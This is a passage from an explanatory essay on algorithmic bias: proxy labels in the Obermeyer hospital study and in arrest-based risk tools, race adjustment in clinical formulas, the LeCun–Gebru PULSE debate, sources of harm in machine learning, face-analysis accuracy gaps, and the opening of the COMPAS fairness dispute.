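Computer scientists usually check how well a model predicts its label for people outside its training data. Predictive validity requires evidence from outside the label, so this check does not establish it. Agreement with another tool can also mislead. COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica examined, would probably agree with other tools that use arrests, because they share the same flaw.

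The consequential row uses "valid" more broadly than usual. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences because measurements shape how people understand the thing measured, which is a fair point about teaching to the test. But treating harm as part of validity makes it harder to say that a measure is accurate and its use is harmful, which is sometimes the case.

### Forty people in need

Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 40 of whom need extra care. The hospital uses high costs as its record of need, and nobody who is well has high costs. In group A, 36 of the 40 have high costs. In group B, where people have more trouble getting to a doctor, only 24 do. A developer builds a model that predicts high costs perfectly.

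| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 40 | 40 |
| People with high costs | 36 | 24 |
| People the model flags | 36 | 24 |
| High-cost people it misses | 0 | 0 |
| Needy people it misses | 4 (10%) | 16 (40%) |

An auditor who compares the flags with costs will find no errors in either group. The auditor may notice that the impact ratio is 24/36 = 0.67, but the disparity seems justified because the base rate of high costs really is 36% in one group and 24% in the other. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the model already predicts its label perfectly. Finding the 16 people missed in group B requires evidence of need from a source other than the bills.

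If the record had missed 10 needy people at random in each group, the model would have been less accurate overall than it is in group A, but both groups would have lost equally.

### The hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a commercial tool. American hospitals and insurers used the tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

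Most researchers who study commercial algorithms have to guess how they work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. Their sample, from 2013 to 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all with insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

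The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Since a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, more severe anaemia and worse kidney function.

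The tool did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. An auditor who compared the scores with costs could therefore have passed the tool.

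But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: transport, jobs and child care that make appointments harder to keep, lower trust in doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. They can't say how much each contributes, but the label is skewed whatever the reasons.

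The hospital wanted to find the patients who would *benefit* most from the programme, and the developers first assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. But someone whose illness nurses can't do much about may have great needs and gain little. The study tests whether cost is a good measure of need, but not whether the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

### What changing the label did

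The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no one can know in advance, and it swapped patients in only one direction, so sick white patients just below the cut-off were never moved above it. The result shows how large the gap in health was, but a hospital that fixed its software should not expect to reach 46.5%.

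A second experiment gives better evidence on that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label each model was trained to predict. They looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
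|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. But the last model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money and matters little to one that runs it to care for sick people.

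Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for most patients, but they did not make up for the bias in the label. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (reported p = 0.83).

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This did not require a new learning method. The result is evidence against the claim, made by a blogger who drew on Raji's thread, that algorithmic bias can never be fixed.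 However, 16% of the excess remained and diagnoses are a weak record of illness, which suggests that the bias was not completely fixed.

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that other manufacturers would follow. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer was still warning that careless use of old health records would "teach algorithms bad lessons". He discusses how far the industry has come since the study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), whose title suggests that the matter remains open. Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are setting up ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist therefore wants hospital leaders to audit tools for equity before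 buying them and to demand transparency from vendors in their contracts.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts have a harder version of the hospital's problem because no laboratory test can check a criminal record. The documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest.

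If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, arrests would understate crime evenly. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, start from a simple identity:

$$\text{crimes} = \frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{arrest rate}}$$

Imagine two neighbourhoods whose residents each commit 200 drug offences a year. Police patrol one more heavily and make 20 arrests there, against 10 in the other. The arrest rates are 10% and 5%, and dividing by them gives 200 offences in both places. Someone who sees only the arrests will conclude that one neighbourhood has twice the crime. (If police then send more patrols there, the skew can grow.)

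The skew can enter a risk tool twice, because earlier arrests are among its inputs and a new arrest is its label. An audit against new arrests will miss it for the same reason that an audit against costs missed the 16 people in group B. Giving two people with the same arrest record the same prediction is fair only if that record means the same thing for both. Yet according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), developers often declare such tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction.

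Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate how much difference this makes. They scored 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, on four tools used in the United States or Britain. Among people matched on age, sex and arrests, Black people scored higher than white people by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

Next they estimated the offences that had not led to arrest. They used a national survey of self-reported behaviour for drug offences and drunk driving, and a survey of victims for theft and violence. They spread these offences across the people in their sample and matched again, this time on arrests and estimated offences together. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points.

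The larger gap is partly synthetic, because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one Texas county and had to assume who committed the unrecorded offences. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the direction of the gap. But matching on arrests alone can make a tool look fairer than it is.

Skewed inputs can cause trouble even when the label is perfectly accurate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves a result of this kind for tools that add up items such as prior arrests and missed court dates. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 people in each group will reoffend, and that 80 of those 100 have a long enough record to be flagged. Of the 900 who won't reoffend, 20% have such a record in group A and 40% in the more heavily policed group B. The tool flags 80 + 180 = 260 people in group A, of whom 31% reoffend, and 80 + 360 = 440 in group B, of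 whom 18% do. Group B therefore has twice as many false alarms, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

### Are violent-crime arrests better?

Many researchers accept that arrests are a poor record of drug and traffic offences because they depend heavily on whom the police stop. These researchers prefer to test risk tools against arrests for violence. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) list three reasons for this preference. The police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent offence. The racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. Earlier studies also found that, among violent crimes known to the police, Black offenders were *less* likely than white offenders to be arrested.

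Victims' descriptions are useful because they don't pass through the police. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared them with arrest figures. In a passage that Sipes quotes in *Department Of Justice Data On Violent Crime And Race*, the bureau concluded that police arrested Black and white people in proportion to their involvement in serious nonfatal violence. Unequal policing therefore does not seem to explain the national difference in arrests between Black and white people for those offences.

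The national totals can match even when the data beneath them contain large errors. Fogliato and colleagues examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The table shows the share of these incidents that ended in arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
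| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For assault and robbery, arrests in these records understate offending by Black people relative to white people, the reverse of what critics of policing usually assume. Much of the difference in arrest rates comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but across Tennessee the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders. Pooling the areas created a gap here, whereas pooling hid gaps in the hiring data.

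Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either would make a tool trained on arrests underestimate the risk of violence in the places with the least protection from it. A developer who assumed that arrests always overstate Black offending, and lowered risk scores to compensate, could make this error worse.

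To separate differences in offending from differences in policing, researchers need a count of offences that doesn't depend on the police. Victim surveys provide one for robbery and assault, but not for drug offences, which have no victim to interview, or for murder. Surveys that ask people about their own behaviour cover drug offences, if people answer honestly. Studies that follow the same people over time can show how often they offend, but most of those that use self-reports have followed young people in a few places.

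Police records alone can't show how closely arrests reflect offending. In 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police, and the records that Fogliato and colleagues used don't identify offenders, so crimes by the same person can't be linked. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race by statistical adjustment, the result changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which crimes they included. A claim that arrests exaggerate one group's offending therefore needs to specify the offence and the place.

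### Race as a correction

If a record means different things in different groups, one remedy is to tell the model which group a person belongs to. Doctors have done this for years, often badly. The standard formula for kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) recounts how the adjustment itself skewed the measurement, making these patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delaying diagnoses and access to transplants.

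*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that medical societies have removed race from their formulas for kidney function, lung function, some heart risks and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The paper also counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. It reports that reviews have found no general rule about the effect of removing race, which can reduce disparities in one tool and increase them in another.

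Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a case where including race helped. They studied 77,836 people aged 40 to 74 in the American South, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease is a standard warning sign. Black participants were less likely than other participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had a slightly higher rate of the cancer.

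A known family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. A model without race as an input has to give family history the same weight for everyone, which in this study meant raising the odds by 26%. That was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants, and the model underestimated Black participants' risk overall. When the researchers added race and let the weight on family history differ by race, the scores matched actual cancer rates better in both groups. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black people would have been in line for screening.

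Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to relatives' cancers missing from Black participants' answers. Those omissions can't explain all of it. Suppose 10 of every 100 people have an affected relative but only 4 report it. The 96 who answer "no" then include 6 who should have said "yes", which slightly raises the average risk among those who answer "no". If family history mattered as much as it does for white participants, a "yes" would still raise the odds by about 66%. For a "yes" to make no difference, some "yes" answers must also be wrong, or family history must matter less for Black participants for some other reason. The researchers allow for other kinds of misreporting, and their results held up when they coded the answers differently and controlled for income, education and insurance.

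The rise to 74.4% also combines the effects of two changes. The new model could discount family history for Black participants, and it could raise the predicted risk for all of them to reflect causes such as poorer access to screening. The main comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The new model was also only slightly better at ranking people by risk. Given a random pair of people, one who got cancer and one who didn't, it gave the higher score to the one who got cancer 61.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the old model and 50% for guessing.

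Critics of race adjustment object that it encourages doctors to mistake social disadvantage for biology, that some adjustments come from racist beliefs or poor data, and that an adjustment can move Black patients into a lower risk category and so deprive them of care. The kidney formula is an example of all three problems. Zink and colleagues accept these objections as reasons to test each adjustment, and add that the real remedy is better data. They could test their own adjustment because cancer registries and death records gave them a fairly trustworthy label.

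Without such a label, adding race to a model can't fix the problem. The hospital tool's scores already matched costs in both groups, so adding race would have changed little. In the example of the two groups of 100, a model given each person's group would still flag 36 people in one and 24 in the other, because those are the correct counts for predicting cost.

### When the measurement is right

In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2. If the hospital could measure illness perfectly, a programme for the sickest patients would therefore select a larger share of the Black patients than of the white patients. When the researchers simulated giving places to those with the worst *predicted* health, 29.2% of places went to Black patients, who contributed 11.9% of the records. Better measurement would have widened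 the disparity in selection, but few people who worry about racial bias would object, because the patients selected received extra care.

An insurer allowed to charge sick people more could use the same accurate scores to set premiums, and Black patients would pay more on average. The insurer would not have misjudged anyone's health. An objection to those premiums has to be about who should bear the cost of illness or why Black patients were sicker in the first place, and a better label would not resolve either question.

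## Does bias come only from the data?

The hospital tool had a bad label, and a label is part of the data. Not every biased algorithm has a fault in its data, though Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, seemed to say in June 2020 that they all do.

LeCun was responding to PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University built to turn blurred photos of faces into sharp ones. Many faces can produce the same blur. PULSE searches the faces an image generator can make for a realistic one that matches the input when shrunk to the same size. On June 20 a Twitter user gave it a blurred but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

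LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because it relied on a network trained on Flickr photos of mostly white people, and that the same program trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She had recently given a tutorial arguing that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

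The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the replies from other researchers. Yoav Goldberg wrote that some systems are biased whatever the data, and that others amplify small biases in the data. El Mahdi El Mhamdi predicted that even a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look black if it minimised absolute error. The direction of that effect is doubtful. Suppose 100 faces fit a blurred image, 75 with a skin brightness of 80 and 25 with a brightness of 30. The guess with the smallest squared error is the mean, 67.5, and the one with the smallest absolute error is the median, 80, which is lighter. But El Mhamdi's general point still holds, because changing the error measure changed the guess while the data stayed the same.

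LeCun protested that the tweet had not said "only", and listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He still considered data the main cause, because modern networks learn features from raw pixels, whereas engineers used to design features by hand, which let their assumptions in. His preferred remedy was to make each category appear equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that balancing the categories is also an algorithmic choice.

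LeCun and Gebru were partly arguing about different questions. LeCun was explaining why one program produced white faces, while Gebru was objecting to a general account of how AI harms people. Charles Isbell brought up *inductive bias*, the built-in preference for some patterns over others that every learning method needs, and LeCun replied that this was not the kind of bias at issue. Once LeCun had listed the five causes, neither side held that data was the only cause. They still disagreed about responsibility and about how much design matters in networks that learn their own features. Isbell worried that blaming the data excuses designers from examining their own assumptions.

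LeCun was probably right that PULSE's mistakes came out white because of its training data. But by his own prediction, a version trained on photos from Senegal would fail on white faces, and no collection of photos can restore details that the blur has removed. PULSE was also designed to return one convincing face, even when many would fit. The Duke researchers responded by adding a section on the bias to their paper, along with a *model card*, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails.

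### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag cite LeCun's tweet in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021). They object to treating data as a finished object, separate from the people and decisions that produced it, though they don't call the tweet false.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses an invented example to show why "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague has a hiring model, trained on people's ratings of candidates, that rarely rates women as suitable. The colleague adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the new records contain the same skewed ratings. The paper's 2021 version makes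 the same contrast but replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack detector.

The 2019 version lists six sources of harm, and the published version adds a seventh, *learning bias*. All seven have "bias" in their names, though few are biases in the statistical sense.

*Historical bias* arises when the problem lies in the world that the data accurately describe. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the results showed women would have matched that figure but might still have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women.

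*Representation bias* occurs when a dataset has too few examples of some of the people or things a system will be used on. About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images used to train and test vision systems, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in photos from Pakistan and India. Random sampling doesn't always prevent this. If 5% of the people in a medical dataset are pregnant, a model has few examples of pregnancy to learn from, even if 5% is the true share in the population.

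*Measurement bias* is the skewed error that affected the hospital's costs and the courts' arrest records.

*Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for groups in which the same facts mean different things. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired local experts to interpret them, because words that look like a threat can be a local rapper's lyrics. The cancer model that gave family history the same weight for everyone also had aggregation bias.

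*Learning bias* arises when choices about how to train a model widen gaps in its performance. *Evaluation bias* arises when developers test a model on people unlike its future users, or report only an average that hides its failures. *Deployment bias* arises when people use a model for something it wasn't built to do, as when a court uses a prediction of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

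### Different models from the same data

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, averaged over all the examples. Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples come from group A and 50 from group B, and the developer can choose between two models.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 39 |
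| Model 2 | 38 of 950 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 43 |

Minimising total error selects model 1, although it is wrong for 40% of group B. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, model 2 is better, with an average error rate of 7% against 21% for model 1. This improvement requires no new or relabelled data.

A large enough network, trained for long enough, might classify both groups correctly without this trade-off. The trade-off gets worse when something limits what the model can learn. Hooker, in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), therefore urges developers to consider how their choices, such as the length of training or the use of privacy techniques, affect groups with few examples. One of Hooker's reasons, as *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, is that fixing the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes will cause harm and to have complete,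 reliable labels for them.

One such limit is compression. Developers often shrink a network so that it will run on a phone, for example by *pruning*, which deletes the connections that matter least to its output. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photos had blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, and even the full networks missed 63% of them. Deleting 95% of the connections lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but false positives, meaning people wrongly labelled blond, rose by 50% for men and 6% for women.

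Those percentages are relative to very different starting points. Converted into error rates, the results look like this:

| | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negatives | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The 50% rise for men was therefore less than half a percentage point. False negatives rose more for women, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The results by age are better evidence that compression hurts some groups more. Errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger people, and both false positives and false negatives rose proportionally more for older people.

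A second limit is *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single person's record can have much influence on the finished model. The usual method works on *gradients*, which are the adjustments that each training example calls for. It *clips* large gradients and then adds random noise:

$$\text{clipped gradient} = g \times \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert$ is the size of the gradient $g$, and $S$ is the largest size allowed. If $S$ is 1, a gradient of size 3 is cut to a third of its size and a gradient of size 12 to a twelfth. Rare examples tend to have large gradients because the model hasn't learned them yet, so clipping reduces their influence more. The noise then obscures much of their remaining influence, because a training batch contains so few rare examples.

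Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of 8s in a standard set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With clipping alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%. With both clipping and noise, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was still 98%. Privacy training also reduced accuracy more on darker faces than on lighter ones when only 500 of 30,000 training images showed darker faces. Rarity doesn't fully explain these losses, since the private model in a test with wildlife photos did well on reptiles, which were fairly rare.

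The digit results also suggest why stopping training early can be risky. Without privacy measures, the gradients for the 8s started about four times as large as those for common digits and took about ten passes through the data to become small. A developer who stops when average accuracy looks good enough may stop before the model has learned the rare cases. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used relatively long training because it gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

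Design choices can also reduce a disparity. One such choice is the *learning rate*, which sets how much a model changes with each adjustment. According to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2025), a high rate makes a model less dependent on *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold in the training data but not in general, such as a link between blond hair and being a woman. The paper emphasizes the role of examples that break the pattern, because a model with a high learning rate gets them confidently wrong, and confident mistakes produce large corrections.

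### Recommendations and exam grades

For Stinson, the clearest evidence that algorithms can be biased comes from recommender systems. Many of them use *collaborative filtering*, which suggests what people with similar tastes have liked. A new song has no listeners, so the system can't recommend it, however good it is. The system recommends already popular songs too often, so they attract more ratings and become even more popular.

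LeCun could reply that missing ratings are a data problem, but the method determines which songs people hear, and so which ratings they supply later. A recommender that analysed the music itself could suggest a new song on the day it came out. The method's biases are statistical, since its recommendations differ systematically from what users would like. Stinson argues that these biases become unfair when they hide work by and for minorities, so that the makers of that work sell less and struggle to fund anything new.

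Another of Stinson's examples doesn't depend on real data. *K-means* is a standard method for sorting points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance from points to cluster centres. If a dataset has one large, spread-out group and one small group some distance away, and the user asks for two clusters, the method can put both centres inside the large group and treat the small group as outliers. Changing the objective gives each group its own centre.

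Britain's 2020 A-level grades are a harder case. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, so it used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no one at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, no pupil there could get one. On average, grades went up for pupils at private schools and down for pupils at state schools in poor areas. Stinson blames the model, because the data included every school's results. One could also blame the choice of data, since a school's past results are a poor measure of what this year's pupil knows. A more complete record of past results would not have helped a brilliant pupil at a struggling school.

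### Gender Shades

During the PULSE dispute, many people were thinking of evidence from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, grouped by sex and skin type. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. MIT News reported that two of the programs misclassified almost half of the women with the darkest skin.

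The test sets developers used could easily hide such failures. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of one government benchmark, compared with 21.3% of the parliamentarians. Suppose a program misclassifies 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. Its accuracy would be 97.5% on the government benchmark but only about 92% on the parliamentarians.

Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports that all three companies (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++) released new versions within seven months of the first audit. On the same photos, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap was evidently not a permanent feature of the technology. The result is weaker evidence about the gap's cause, because an outside audit can't show whether new data, new design or both produced the improvement.

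### Skin, hair and make-up

Many people concluded from Gender Shades that the programs had seen too few dark-skinned faces in training. Researchers at IBM, which had an interest in the answer, tested whether skin colour itself was responsible. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the set of parliamentarians and ran IBM's program on it. The program correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women, 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women and more than 99% of the men.

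They then changed only the brightness of the skin in each photo. Lightening the skin corrected the classification of only 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with one method and 9 with another. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. Skin colour alone therefore explains little of the gap.

Hair length did not fully explain the gap, although 29 of the 33 misclassified women with darker skin had short hair. Among short-haired women, the program correctly classified 75% of those with darker skin and 90% of those with lighter skin. The gap also remained in other classifiers given only the face, with the hair cropped out.

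Finally, the researchers trained their own network on celebrity photos and looked for the smallest part of each image that gave the same classification. For women, this was often the lips, eyes and cheeks, especially with make-up. They suggest that the network had learned to associate make-up with being female because celebrities wear so much of it in photographs. Differences in face shape between women of European and African descent could add to the problem.

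The make-up explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't add or remove make-up to see whether the classification changed, and they examined their own network, not IBM's product. If the explanation is right, the problem does come from the data, as LeCun's general diagnosis holds, but the suggested remedy wouldn't fix it. A training set with equal numbers of men and women would still lead the network to associate lipstick with women. Muthukumar and colleagues want training photos that vary by profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

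### Recognising a person

Police and border agencies mostly use software to decide whether two photos show the same person, which is a different task from classifying gender. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two tasks as separate lines of research, and the gender classification error rates from Gender Shades can't be applied to face matching.

Face recognition software gives a pair of photos a similarity score and counts them as a match if the score is above a threshold. According to *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), photos of two different women tend to score higher than photos of two different men, while two photos of the same woman tend to score lower than two photos of the same man. Both tendencies make errors more likely for women. The gap persisted in photos with neutral expressions and uncovered foreheads.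 Excluding photos with make-up made it easier to match a woman with herself but harder to distinguish her from other women.

The researchers also trained a face recognition system from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, and the gap in accuracy remained. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes an experiment in which a training set of 75% women and 25% men came closest to equal accuracy, but that mix generally didn't give the best accuracy for women, for men or on average. The paper attributes the gap to hairstyles, make-up and face shape.

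NIST, a US government agency, regularly tests commercial face recognition. In 2019, it found that most algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. It now publishes a running comparison, *FRTE Demographics*, and last updated the main table in March 2025. For each algorithm, the table gives the false positive rates for the best and worst of 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio of the two rates. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. These pairs are hard to tell apart because both people have the same sex, age group and region of birth.

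A low false match rate can still produce many errors in a large search. Suppose police compare one photo with photos of a million people from a single group. At a rate of 3 per 100,000, they should expect 30 false matches, or 300 if the group's rate is ten times higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, as of March 2026.

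NIST traces the two kinds of error to different causes. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of one person, depend heavily on picture quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or isn't adjusted for very tall or short people, can create a gap between groups. False positives occur even with excellent photos, mainly because some faces have similar anatomy, and they can be more common for a group with too few people in the training data. Better airport lighting should therefore reduce false negatives but won't do much about false positives.

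Newer software seems to be improving on at least one related task, estimating a person's age. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between groups were shrinking among the latest algorithms.

### Matching the fix to the cause

Suresh and Guttag avoid giving a table of remedies because it might suggest that a complete list exists. Still, their analysis rules out some common mistakes. The table here combines their suggestions with conclusions from the cases above.

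| Source of harm | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Deliberately sampling some groups more or less than their real share | More data that reflect the same history |
| Representation | Collecting more examples of the missing people | A new label |
| Measurement | A better label or more careful annotation | More records with the same faulty label |
| Aggregation | Letting the model treat a feature differently in different groups | Hiding group membership from the model |
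| Learning | Changing the loss, the length of training or the amount of compression | Tuning the model for average accuracy |
| Evaluation | A more representative test set, with results for each group | A higher score on the old test set |
| Deployment | Showing users how uncertain a prediction is | A more accurate model that people misuse in the same way |

If a heart-attack detector misses too many women and the developer doesn't know why, they can train it on a quarter, then half, then all of the available records of women. If the error rate keeps falling, more records will probably help. If it stops falling early, the problem is more likely to be in the label, the model or the features. But this test can mislead when the labels themselves are biased. A hiring model's measured errors, for example, might fall steadily only because the model is getting better at reproducing skewed ratings.

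Developers who have no record of people's race or sex can't compare the groups. For them, Hooker and colleagues suggest looking at the images on which full and compressed networks disagree. In the blond-hair experiment, the full networks classified only about half of these images correctly, and underrepresented attributes were more common among them. A person can then inspect a few thousand difficult photos instead of the whole collection, but still has to work out why they are difficult.

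Remedies can also conflict. A common fix for a small group is to use its examples several times during training, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this invalidates the usual calculation of the privacy guarantee, which assumes that no record has extra influence. A hospital that has promised its patients differential privacy can't simply count its 500 rarest cases ten times each, and may have to find more such patients instead.

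## Why can an algorithm not satisfy every definition of fairness?

Definitions of fairness can conflict even when nothing is wrong with a tool's data or design. The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk tool that the software company Northpointe sold to American courts. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported large racial disparities in the tool's mistakes. Northpointe replied that COMPAS treated black and white defendants alike. Each side had figures to support its claim, and the two sets of figures did not contradict each other.

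### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. (Arrests are a flawed record of crime, but both sides relied on them.)

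ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. Calling those defendants "flagged", the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
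| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

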